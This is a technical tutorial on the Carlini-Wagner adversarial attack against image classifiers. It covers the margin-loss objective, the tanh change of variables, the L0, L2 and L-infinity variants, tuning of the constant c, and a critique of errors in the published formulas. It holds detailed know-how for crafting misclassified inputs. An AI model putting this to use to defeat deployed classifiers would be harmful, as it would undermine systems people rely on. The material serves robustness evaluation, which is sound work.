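# The Carlini-Wagner attack: objective, confidence parameter and learning-rate tuning

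## What the attack does and the terms needed to follow it

The Carlini-Wagner attack is an algorithm for finding inputs that a neural network misclassifies. Given a trained classifier, an input and a target class, it returns the nearest input it can find that the classifier assigns to that class. For example, given a picture of a handwritten 7 and the target class "2", it returns a picture that a person would usually still read as a 7 but the network reads as a 2. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to test defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped nearly all earlier attacks. Researchers now use it mostly to estimate a network's robustness, for which the distance to the nearest misclassified input is a natural measure.

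### Classifiers, logits and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function F that maps an input x, which is a list of n numbers, to m probabilities, one for each class. For a grey-scale image the n numbers are pixel intensities on a scale from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three of them per pixel. The last operation in the network is the softmax, which turns m raw scores of any size into positive numbers that sum to 1:

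$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The raw scores Z(x) are the logits. The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's output, C(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit because the softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

An adversarial example is an input x' = x + δ that is close to x but that the model gets wrong. The change δ is the perturbation, and its size under a stated distance is the distortion. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and compared these perturbations with random noise. When handwritten digits were covered in random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, the network still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations with about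 a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced its accuracy to zero. Harmful directions are therefore rare, and an attack has to search for them.

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class t, so it needs C(x') = t, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They report targeted results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. On their network for MNIST, the standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, the mean L2 distance was 1.36 for the easiest target, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. A distance quoted without the rule for picking targets could therefore be off by nearly a factor of two.

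The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access, but the Carlini-Wagner attack needs only the architecture and weights, which it uses to compute gradients. Few real attackers have that much access, but NIST studies the white-box case because it tests a system against the worst-case adversary. Carlini and Wagner add that an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute, attack it and apply the results to the original model.

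### Three distances

The literature mostly uses three definitions of "close". For an example image of three grey pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04) gives x' = (0.53, 0.20, 0.86).

- The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
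- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel, regardless of sign. Here it is 0.04.

On a larger image, the three distances can differ greatly. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 0.28 and an L-infinity distance of 0.01. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 distance, but the L0 distance is 1 and the L-infinity distance is 0.28. Carlini and Wagner built a version of their attack for each distance. The L2 version is the basic one, and the L0 version uses it as a subroutine. They don't claim that any of the three distances matches human perception.

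All the figures above assume pixel intensities between 0 and 1. On the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, the L2 distance of 0.05 becomes 12.75 for the same image.

### The problem to solve

With these terms the task fits in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & D(x, x+\delta)\\ \text{such that}\quad & C(x+\delta) = t\\ & x+\delta \in [0,1]^n\end{aligned}$$

D is the chosen distance. The last line, the box constraint, keeps every pixel within its valid range, so the result is still an image.

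Gradient descent can't work with the middle line, which Carlini and Wagner call "highly non-linear". It changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that makes some quantity fall fastest, so it needs a quantity that responds to small changes. A class label does not. Suppose the target is the third class for the classifier with logits 2, 1 and 0. A small step that raises the third logit from 0 to 0.3 is progress, but C returns the first class both before and after it. The label's slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary between two classes, where the label jumps, so gradient descent gets no direction from it in either case.

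### What earlier methods supplied

Szegedy and colleagues had already found a way round this, and the Carlini-Wagner attack inherits its outline. They dropped the class constraint and put a penalty in its place:

$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, t)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target class. Small steps change this loss even when the label stays the same, as in the example, where raising the third logit to 0.3 lowers the loss from 2.41 to 2.14. To minimise the sum, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each coordinate within set limits.

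The constant c sets the weight given to a short perturbation relative to a low loss. If c is too large, the best solution stays near x and keeps the old label, and if it is too small, the solution reaches the target class but is further from x than necessary. The method therefore runs a line search, solving the whole problem for different values of c to find the one at which the solution just reaches the target class. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper specifies the smallest c that works, but since c multiplies the distance in its formula, the largest should give the shortest perturbation. For a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, the procedure would give the exact answer. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Szegedy and colleagues present their result as an approximation.

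*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster method, fast gradient sign. It computes the gradient of the training loss J once and shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)). The method treats the network as linear around x, which is exact for logistic regression and a rough approximation for deeper networks. Its advantage is speed rather than a small perturbation.

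Carlini and Wagner kept the older method's penalty and its search over the constant c. They replaced the cross-entropy with a margin loss f, computed from the logits, and moved c from the distance term to the loss term, so the objective is distance + c · f. A large c therefore favours reaching the target class, whereas in the older method it favoured staying close to the original input.

### A successful attack gives an upper bound

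A successful run gives an upper bound on the distance from the original input to the nearest adversarial example. If the run returns an example at an L2 distance of 1.5, the nearest one is at most 1.5 away. It might be 0.9 away, and the run would look the same. A failed run gives no bound. A lower bound requires proving that no input within a given radius gets the wrong label, which is far harder.

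How loose the bound is depends on how well the attack searches. On one MNIST network with random targets, Carlini and Wagner found that fast gradient sign succeeded in 42% of cases, with a mean L-infinity distance of 0.26 over those successes. On the same network, a version that takes many small steps and their own L-infinity attack both always succeeded, with mean distances of 0.19 and 0.16.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives some evidence of how far the distortion found by the Carlini-Wagner attack is above the true minimum. The study started from adversarial examples that the attack had found, then ran Reluplex, a program that either proves that a given radius around an input contains no adversarial example or produces one. Narrowing the radius brought the result closer to the true minimum. The tests used ten MNIST images, with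 nine target classes for each. On an ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases, and in those the mean L-infinity distance fell from 0.042 to 0.038, an average improvement of about 12%. On a network defended by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, it finished 81 of 90, again with an average improvement of about 12%.

The gap between the attack's result and the true minimum averaged 12%, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. In these cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Restarting from random nearby points did not help much. When the attack did poorly on an image for one target class, it tended to do poorly for the others too. The networks had only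 24 neurons in each hidden layer, because the time needed for exact verification grows too fast for anything much bigger. Nobody can run the same check on a full-sized image classifier, so the gap there is unknown.

All of these errors can only make a model look more robust than it is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure robustness as the share of inputs for which the attack's distance exceeds a budget ε. If the true minimum for an image is 0.8 and the attack returns 1.1, the image is wrongly counted as robust at a budget of 1.0. A poor search cannot make a model look less robust, because a valid adversarial example within the budget proves that the input is not robust at that budget. Scionis and colleagues point out that different configurations of a single attack can return different distances for the same input, and that a high score may reflect a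 strong defence or a weak attack. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, gave this ambiguity as their reason for publishing standard attack code.

Configuration can have a large effect. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 attack implementations on a score where 100% means matching, on every input, the shortest distance that any attack in the pool found. Under the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in another library's version. They traced the drop to a single parameter, the number of random starts. The lower-scoring version used 5 instead of 1, and the extra starts used up the computing budget.

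The L-infinity versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack also scored near the bottom on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at 62.5%. The benchmark allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per input, or roughly 1,000 optimiser steps, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the attack's usual run. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, about 200 times as many in total. The low score may be due as much to the short run as to the attack's design.

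Anyone who measures robustness with the Carlini-Wagner attack therefore has four settings to choose and to report:

- The constant c is the weight of the margin loss against the distortion.
- The confidence κ (kappa) is the lead, in logits, that the target class must reach over every other class.
- The learning rate is the step size of the optimiser that searches for the perturbation. It has no connection with the rate used to train the classifier.
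- The number of steps is how long that optimiser runs for each value of c.

The cleverhans library uses five parameters for the same four choices because it searches for c, which requires a starting value and a number of search rounds. A poor choice of c, learning rate or step count makes the distance larger than necessary or causes the attack to fail. Raising κ also generally increases the distance, but as a deliberate trade for an adversarial example that the network misclassifies by a wider margin.

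## Writing the objective: distance, margin loss and input bounds

Gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly, because the class constraint has no gradient to follow and some of the steps it would take violate the box constraint. The Carlini-Wagner objective turns the class constraint into a penalty and removes the box constraint with a change of variables.

### From a constraint to a penalty

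Carlini and Wagner first rewrite the class constraint using a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns the input to the target class:

$$C(x+\delta)=t \iff f(x+\delta)\le 0$$

This is the same constraint in a different notation. But f, unlike the label, can slope towards success while the attack is still failing, so it can join the distance in the quantity to minimise:

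$$\text{minimise}\quad D(x,x+\delta)+c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Carlini and Wagner state that for some c > 0 the two problems have the same solution. In a toy problem with one pixel, the pixel starts at 0.1 and δ is the change to it. The distance is δ², and the target class trails the leading class by 2 − 4δ logits, so the label changes at δ = 0.5. The loss f is max(2 − 4δ, 0). While δ is below 0.5, the objective is δ² + c(2 − 4δ), which is lowest at δ = 2c. With c = 0.1 the minimum is at δ = 0.2, where the label has not changed. With c = 0.25 the minimum is at δ = 0.5. It stays there for every larger c, because beyond δ = 0.5 f is zero and the objective is just δ², which increases with δ.

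Without the floor, the minimum would keep moving as c grows. With c = 0.4, it would be at δ = 0.8, 60% further than necessary.

The threshold of 0.25 is specific to this classifier. If all its logits were ten times larger, the gap would be 20 − 40δ and the threshold would be 0.025. A real optimiser also does not find the exact minimum, and a c far above the threshold can send it in a poor direction. The attack therefore searches for a suitable c for each input.

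### The margin loss by hand

The f in the finished attack is the margin loss:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. The outer maximum puts a floor under the loss. Carlini and Wagner chose κ = 0 in their experiments, which set this floor at zero.

Take the classifier with logits (2, 1, 0) again, with the third class as the target. The highest other logit is 2 and the target's is 0, so f = 2. Suppose some steps later the logits are (1.5, 0.9, 1.4). Now f = 0.1 and the network still returns the first class. A few more steps bring the logits to (1.2, 0.9, 1.5). The attack has succeeded, and because the difference is −0.3, the floor sets f to 0. Since f is now flat, only the distance term still has a gradient, and it moves the input back towards the original until the target's lead is almost gone. With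 κ = 1, the same logits would give f = −0.3, and the loss would keep increasing the target's lead until it reached 1.

Only two logits affect the loss at any moment. In the example, these are the first and the third. The second has no effect unless it exceeds the first.

At an exact tie, f is 0, which meets the condition, but the label depends on how the software breaks ties. Carlini (2016) avoids this in *l0_attack.py*, the program for the L0 version of the attack, by requiring a lead of 0.01. The L2 program, which *l2 attack* copies, computes the loss as max(0, highest other logit − target logit + κ). This is the published formula plus κ, so the slopes are identical, but once a run reaches the full lead, the loss is 0 in the program and −κ in the formula. To find the highest other logit, the program replaces the target's logit with −10,000. Using zero instead would give the wrong answer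 whenever all the other logits were negative.

An untargeted attack reverses the subtraction. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg et al., 2025) gives the loss as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, with the same floor as in the targeted case. For logits of (2, 1, 0) with the first class correct, the loss is 2 − 1 = 1.

### The seven losses that Carlini and Wagner compared

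The margin loss performed best of seven candidates. In the table below, gap_F is the highest probability among the other classes minus the target's probability, and gap_Z is the same difference in logits. Softplus is log(1 + e^u), a smooth version of max(u, 0). The two middle columns show each published formula's value at the logits (2, 1, 0), where the attack has not yet succeeded, and (1.2, 0.9, 1.5), where it has. The last two columns show Carlini and Wagner's MNIST results for random targets with the tanh change of variables.

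| Loss | Published formula | Before success | After success | Mean distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 1 − cross-entropy | −1.41 | 0.17 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2, probability margin | max(gap_F, 0) | 0.58 | 0 | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3, smooth probability margin | softplus(gap_F) − log 2 | 0.33 | −0.05 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4, shortfall from one half | max(0.5 − F_t, 0) | 0.41 | 0.06 | 4.03 | 55% |
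| f5, log probability | −log(2F_t − 2) | undefined | undefined | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6, logit margin | max(gap_Z, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7, smooth logit margin | softplus(gap_Z) − log 2 | 1.43 | −0.14 | 3.53 | 100% |

The stated condition requires the loss to be positive before the attack succeeds and zero or less afterward. Both probability margins and both logit margins meet this condition. The f4 loss stays positive after success here because the target class leads with only 44% of the probability, so f4 meets the condition in only one direction.

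The published f1 has the wrong sign. It is negative while the attack is failing, and minimising it would drive the input away from the target. The published f5 is undefined because it takes the logarithm of 2F_t − 2, which is never positive when F_t is a probability. Both look like leftovers from an earlier draft of the paper, in which the formulas described an untargeted attack and used the probability of the correct class, F_s. In that draft, 1 − cross-entropy has the right sign because an untargeted attack should raise the cross-entropy of the correct class. The draft's f5, −log(2 − 2F_s), is defined for any F_s below 1.

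When repaired in the natural way for a targeted attack, f1 and f5 both equal the cross-entropy minus a constant, with f5 becoming −log(2F_t). The two losses would then have the same slope everywhere, yet Carlini and Wagner report means of 4.35 and 3.58. Either one of the rows comes from some other function, or the procedure treated the two losses differently elsewhere, for instance in the search for c. The cross-entropy figure is therefore the least certain in the table.

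The design was otherwise thorough. Carlini and Wagner tested each of the 21 pairings of a loss with a method for the box constraint on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they searched over c in 20 steps and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser at each value. They found the same ordering of losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and published the MNIST numbers.

The means cover only successful attacks, which makes losses that often fail look better than they are. For random targets, the probability margin's mean of 3.22 is lower than the logit margin's 3.47, but it covers only the 44% of instances where the attack succeeded. From the easiest to random to hardest targets, the probability margin's success rate falls from 80% to 44% to 18%, and its mean falls from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93 because the difficult instances drop out of the average. The logit margin always succeeds, and its mean rises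 from 1.94 to 3.47 to 6.03, as expected when targets get harder.

The evidence for preferring f6 to f5 or f7 is weak, since all three always succeed and their means differ by about 3% at most. Carlini and Wagner describe a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst losses, but in this comparison the gap among losses that always succeed is 25%. The gap was wider in the earlier draft's untargeted test, where the means were 2.03 for cross-entropy and 1.11 for the logit margin.

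These means also can't be compared directly with the MNIST distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that the paper reports later for the same three kinds of target, because the scales differ. The means are probably squared distances, since the objective contains the squared distance and the squares of the later figures (1.85, 3.10 and 6.76) are close to the 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 above. If so, the 25% gap is only about 12% in actual distance.

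### Why losses on probabilities need a constant that does not exist

The slope of a loss computed from probabilities changes greatly between the original input and the adversarial example. To show this, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it. The target's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9 over the first 1,000 test images of both datasets. The softmax turns a linear rise in a logit into an S-shaped curve in probability, almost flat at the start and steep near the class boundary.

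The f4 loss is the amount by which the target's probability, p, falls short of one half. Its slope with respect to the target's logit has size p(1 − p), which is about a millionth when p is one in a million and 0.25 when p is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

The constant c has to balance this changing slope against the distance term. An unsquared distance adds 1 to the objective for each unit the input moves from the original, so the input moves only if c times the gradient exceeds 1. With a starting gradient of 2⁻²⁰, c must be at least 2²⁰, about a million. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average for f4 was indeed 10⁶. Near the boundary, the gradient is 2¹⁹ times larger, so the same c makes the loss outweigh the distance by a factor of about half a million.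 Gradient descent then takes whatever route lowers the loss fastest, however far it leads from the original. Squaring the distance reduces the problem at the start but doesn't solve it. The squared distance has no slope at the original image, so any c produces some movement, but with c = 1 and a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ the input would settle only about 0.0000005 away.

If the loss is flat at the start of the path, no fixed c works at both ends. The probability margins f2 and f3 have this problem, which is consistent with their 44% success rate. A margin on logits has a roughly constant slope along the whole path, so the same c works throughout.

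Carlini and Wagner apply the argument to f1 as well as f4, and their text swaps the two labels in places. The argument does not fit an ordinary targeted cross-entropy. The slope of that loss with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, which is close to −1 at the start, when the target's probability p is tiny. Its weakness is that it keeps falling past the decision boundary. At the logits (1.2, 0.9, 1.5) the attack has already succeeded, but the slope is still −0.56, so the optimiser keeps adding distance to gain more confidence. In the earlier draft of the paper, Carlini and Wagner made this criticism of the untargeted cross-entropy, which leads gradient descent to "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples".

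Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test, usually leaves cross-entropy with a gradient of zero at the start of the attack. It trains the network with the logits divided by a temperature, here 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The network compensates by learning larger logits, and the mean sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At that size, most softmax outputs and their gradients round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The older L-BFGS attack failed with cross-entropy because it had no gradient to follow, but it worked once Carlini and Wagner switched it to their logit loss.

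Passing probabilities to the attack by mistake would make the loss flat at the start again. To prevent this, Carlini's program stops with an error if the model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

### Keeping the input valid with tanh

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. Neither the loss nor the distance enforces this limit, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to enforce it.

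- Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel back into the range from 0 to 1. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as Adam, because the clipping changes the input without changing the information they carry.
- Clipped gradient descent lets x + δ leave the range but clips it on the way into f. If a pixel drifts to 1.3, the network receives 1. A small change to that pixel then makes no difference to f, so its slope is zero even when bringing the pixel down to 0.8 would help.
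- The tanh change of variables replaces the pixel with a function that cannot leave the range. The optimiser adjusts a free variable w, and the pixel value is ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The tanh function takes any real number to a value between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving gives a value between 0 and 1, so w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. With this substitution the box constraint disappears, and the L2 attack becomes:

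$$\text{minimise over } w:\quad \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

Here f is the margin loss from above, and δ is ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x. The tanh enforces the box constraint, and c weights the margin loss. The documentation of adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a software library of attacks, has the same formula but describes c as a parameter for the box constraint.

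To start from the original image, a program has to invert the tanh formula, which gives w = arctanh(2x − 1). A pixel of 0.9 gives w = 1.10, but a pixel of exactly 0 or 1, such as the black background of an MNIST digit, has no finite w. Hyperion, another software toolkit, avoids this by shrinking 2x − 1 by one part in a million before inverting, which puts a fully white pixel at w = 7.25. The tanh curve is so flat there that a small change in w changes the pixel by only about a millionth as much, so saturated pixels move slowly at first.

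Inputs with a different range need a different scaling. Hyperion uses scale · tanh(w) + offset, where the scale is half the width of the range and the offset is its midpoint. For a signal between −1 and 1, the scale is 1 and the offset is 0. The *l2 attack* program takes pixels between −0.5 and 0.5 and uses tanh(w)/2. This range is as wide as the range from 0 to 1, so distances are the same in both.

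The measured advantage of tanh is small. For the logit margin with random targets, the mean distortions were 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping. In the earlier draft's untargeted test, they were 1.11, 1.27 and 1.16. Tanh was best or close to best in both tests, while the order of projection and clipping reversed. The box method mattered far more for the weak losses. The probability margin succeeded 44% of the time with tanh and 74% with projection, but the mean distortion of those successes rose from 3.22 to 15.06. Replacing tanh with projection in an attack that uses the logit margin should therefore make little difference, provided the optimiser works well with projection's clipping.

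With the change of variables, the optimizer can still get stuck in local minima, so Carlini and Wagner add random restarts. They draw the starting points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the best adversarial example found so far. In the draft, they reported that restarts reduced distortion by 12% on average, but restarts helped little in the later comparison with exact verification.

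### Rounding to whole pixel values

8-bit image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the optimiser works with real numbers. A pixel value of 0.53, for example, corresponds to 135.15, which the file cannot store. Carlini and Wagner ignore this mismatch during the search and round each pixel to the nearest whole number at the end.

Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, or about 0.002. This rarely matters for fast gradient sign with ε = 0.1, which shifts every pixel by about 25 levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack finds much smaller perturbations, so the rounding errors can be large in comparison. If the errors are uniformly distributed between minus half a level and plus half a level, their L2 norm is about 0.03 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 0.06 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The mean distortion for the easiest CIFAR-10 target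 was 0.17, so the rounding error there is more than a third as large as the perturbation. Errors in random directions have little effect on most inputs, but with κ = 0 the search stops almost on the class boundary, where rounding may be enough to restore the original label.

When rounding makes an adversarial example fail, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search over images with whole-number pixel values, changing one pixel at a time. They report that this never failed, and all their success rates are for images after rounding. An implementation that checks for success only before rounding may count as successes some images that lose their wrong label when saved to a file.

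### The L0 variant

The L0 distance counts changed pixels. A change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 0.5, so the distance has no useful gradient. The L0 attack therefore uses the L2 attack to identify which pixels it can leave unchanged.

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change. At the start this is all of them.
2. Score each pixel by how much its change helped to lower the loss.
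3. Return the lowest-scoring pixels to their original values and keep them there for the rest of the run.
4. Repeat from the latest solution, and stop when the L2 attack can no longer reach the target class. The last successful image is the result.

The L0 attack scores each pixel by multiplying its change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner say to fix the pixel with the smallest product g_i · δ_i, but this picks the wrong pixel if the products keep their signs. Suppose one pixel has gradient −4 and change 0.3, and another has gradient −1 and change 0.05. The products are −1.2 and −0.05. The first pixel contributed more to reducing f, but its product is smaller, so the attack would discard it. Carlini's program uses absolute values, which gives 1.2 and 0.05 and discards the second pixel, as the method intends. Ignoring the gradient and choosing pixels only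 by the size of their change gave L0 distances 1.5 times as high.

The program differs from the paper's description in other ways that save time. It fixes several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. If all 784 pixels of a digit have changed, the limit is nine in the first round. It also ends each L2 run at the first success instead of continuing to shrink the perturbation. The search for c is the same in both, starting from a very low value and doubling it after each failure.

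The attack stops when it cannot remove any more pixels, but the remaining set may still be larger than the smallest possible one. JSMA, the main earlier method, works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding the most promising ones. For random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the better of two JSMA versions changed 45. Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to the information in a finished adversarial example, which the L0 attack uses to identify unnecessary pixels, whereas JSMA has to select useful pixels without it. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, the L0 attack changed 410 pixels on average, or about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for MNIST.

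### The L-infinity variant

The L-infinity distance equals the largest change to any pixel, so its gradient is nonzero only for that pixel. The gradient is zero for every other pixel, including one whose change is almost as large.

Suppose two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49. In each step the margin loss pushes both up by 0.01, and the distance term pulls the larger one down by 0.02. The changes keep alternating between 0.50 and 0.49 for one pixel and 0.49 and 0.50 for the other. Carlini and Wagner saw this kind of oscillation when they minimised the L-infinity norm directly, and the results were very poor.

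Grindstaff and colleagues trace the same behaviour to gradient descent on any maximum of several functions. Their example is the larger of x₁² + 2x₂ and x₁² − 2x₂, which has its minimum at (0, 0). The slope in x₂ stays the same size however close x₂ is to zero, so steps of a fixed size jump back and forth across the minimum, and the search had not converged after 100 steps. The problem gets worse with more functions, because each step lowers only one of them. An L-infinity norm takes a maximum over every pixel. The margin loss takes one only over the classes, which Grindstaff and colleagues consider usually harmless because there are few of them.

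The L-infinity attack replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

$$\text{minimise}\quad c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i \max(|\delta_i|-\tau,\;0)$$

The published formula omits the absolute value around δ_i, which would leave large negative changes unpenalized. With τ = 0.45 and changes of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.09. Minimizing it shrinks both large changes together, while the small one can still grow to 0.45 without penalty.

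The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution in which every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and restarts from that solution. It stops when some change remains above τ. Reaching the mean MNIST distance of 0.16 takes about 17 reductions, and reaching the CIFAR-10 mean of 0.013 takes about 41. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* (Villalba, 2020) also uses a factor of 0.9 by default and, like Carlini and Wagner, doubles c where necessary. A factor closer to 1 would lower the threshold in finer steps but require more rounds.

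Of the three variants, the L∞ attack had the smallest lead over earlier work. Carlini and Wagner compared it with iterative gradient sign, the many-step version of fast gradient sign. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the mean distance was 0.013 for their attack and 0.014 for iterative gradient sign. With the easiest target, iterative gradient sign did better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner claim that their attacks find closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset.

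Carlini and Wagner also claim that the attack can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes a pixel value by one level, which is 1/255 or about 0.0039, and matches the mean distortion of 0.004 for untargeted attacks. The mean was 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for random targets and 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) for the least likely class. Flipping the lowest bit is therefore enough for a typical untargeted attack, but on average not for a chosen label.

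### The L2 results of 2017

The L2 attack's main rival was DeepFool, which treats the network as if flat surfaces separated its classes, steps towards the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the easiest target class. On 1,000 test images per dataset, both attacks always succeeded, with these mean L2 distances:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
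|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet (untargeted) | 0.32 | 0.91 |

DeepFool's distances were 1.6, 5 and 2.8 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack's. Carlini and Wagner say their L0 and L2 attacks produce 2 to 10 times less distortion than earlier attacks, which slightly overstates the L2 improvement on MNIST.

The L2 attack again succeeded every time against defensively distilled networks. The mean distance for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the defence adds almost nothing. That is fair as a claim about whether close adversarial examples exist, but the increase in distance of about 80% on CIFAR-10 is not small.

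Finding adversarial examples at shorter distances took more computation. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L-infinity attacks typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none needed more than a few minutes per image. Two years later, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) still named the Carlini-Wagner attack as the state of the art for small L2 perturbations, but said it needed too many iterations for adversarial training, which requires fresh adversarial examples throughout training.

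## Choosing the constant c

The constant c sets the weight of the margin loss relative to the distance. If c is too small, the input stops short of the target class, as in the one-pixel example, because moving further would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the loss term. If c is large, the attack usually succeeds, but the distance is larger. Carlini and Wagner explain that the first steps of gradient descent then follow whichever direction lowers the loss most easily, regardless of distance.

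### The sweep on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested how much the choice of c matters by running the attack on MNIST with the logit margin, the best of their seven losses. They tried values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were further from the original images. The useful range for this network was therefore about 0.1 to 1.

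Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. This rule gave a distance no more than 5% above the optimum in 70% of cases, and no more than 30% above it in 98% of cases. The optimum here is the solution at the best value of c, which may not be the nearest adversarial example, so these percentages measure only the extra distance caused by the rule for c and not the other errors of gradient descent. Because the rule did worse in the remaining 2% of cases, it is worth keeping the closest example from every c tried, and not just the one from the smallest c that worked.

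### A linear model of the threshold

A simple model shows what the smallest working c depends on. Let m be the logit gap at the original input, meaning the highest other logit minus the target's. Let G be the norm of the gap's gradient, which is the number of logits by which the gap shrinks per unit of L2 distance in the steepest direction. If the network is linear near the input, the gap after moving a distance d in that direction is m − Gd. With the squared distance of the finished attack, the objective is

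$$d^2 + c\cdot\max(m-Gd,\;-\kappa)$$

Until the loss reaches its floor, the slope of this objective is 2d − cG, so the lowest point is at d = cG/2. The target class reaches the required lead κ at d = (m + κ)/G. The attack succeeds if cG/2 is at least that large, which gives a threshold for c and a distortion:

$$c^*=\frac{2(m+\kappa)}{G^2},\qquad d^*=\frac{m+\kappa}{G}$$

With m = 2, G = 4 and κ = 0, the threshold c* is 0.25 and the distortion is 0.5. The one-pixel example in the previous section has the same numbers because it is this model in one dimension.

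Below the threshold c*, the input covers a fraction c/c* of the distance. At c = 0.1 it stops at 0.2, which is 40% of the way, with a gap of 1.2 logits left. A failed run like this gives an estimate of the threshold. It closed 40% of the gap at c = 0.1, so c* is about 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. On a real network this estimate is rough, and it assumes the run had enough steps to settle.

*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes c as a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the optimal value changes as a constraint is tightened. In the linear model, c* is the rate at which the squared distance grows with κ. Raising κ from 0 to 0.1 raises the squared distance from 0.25 to about 0.276, an increase of roughly 0.25 per logit.

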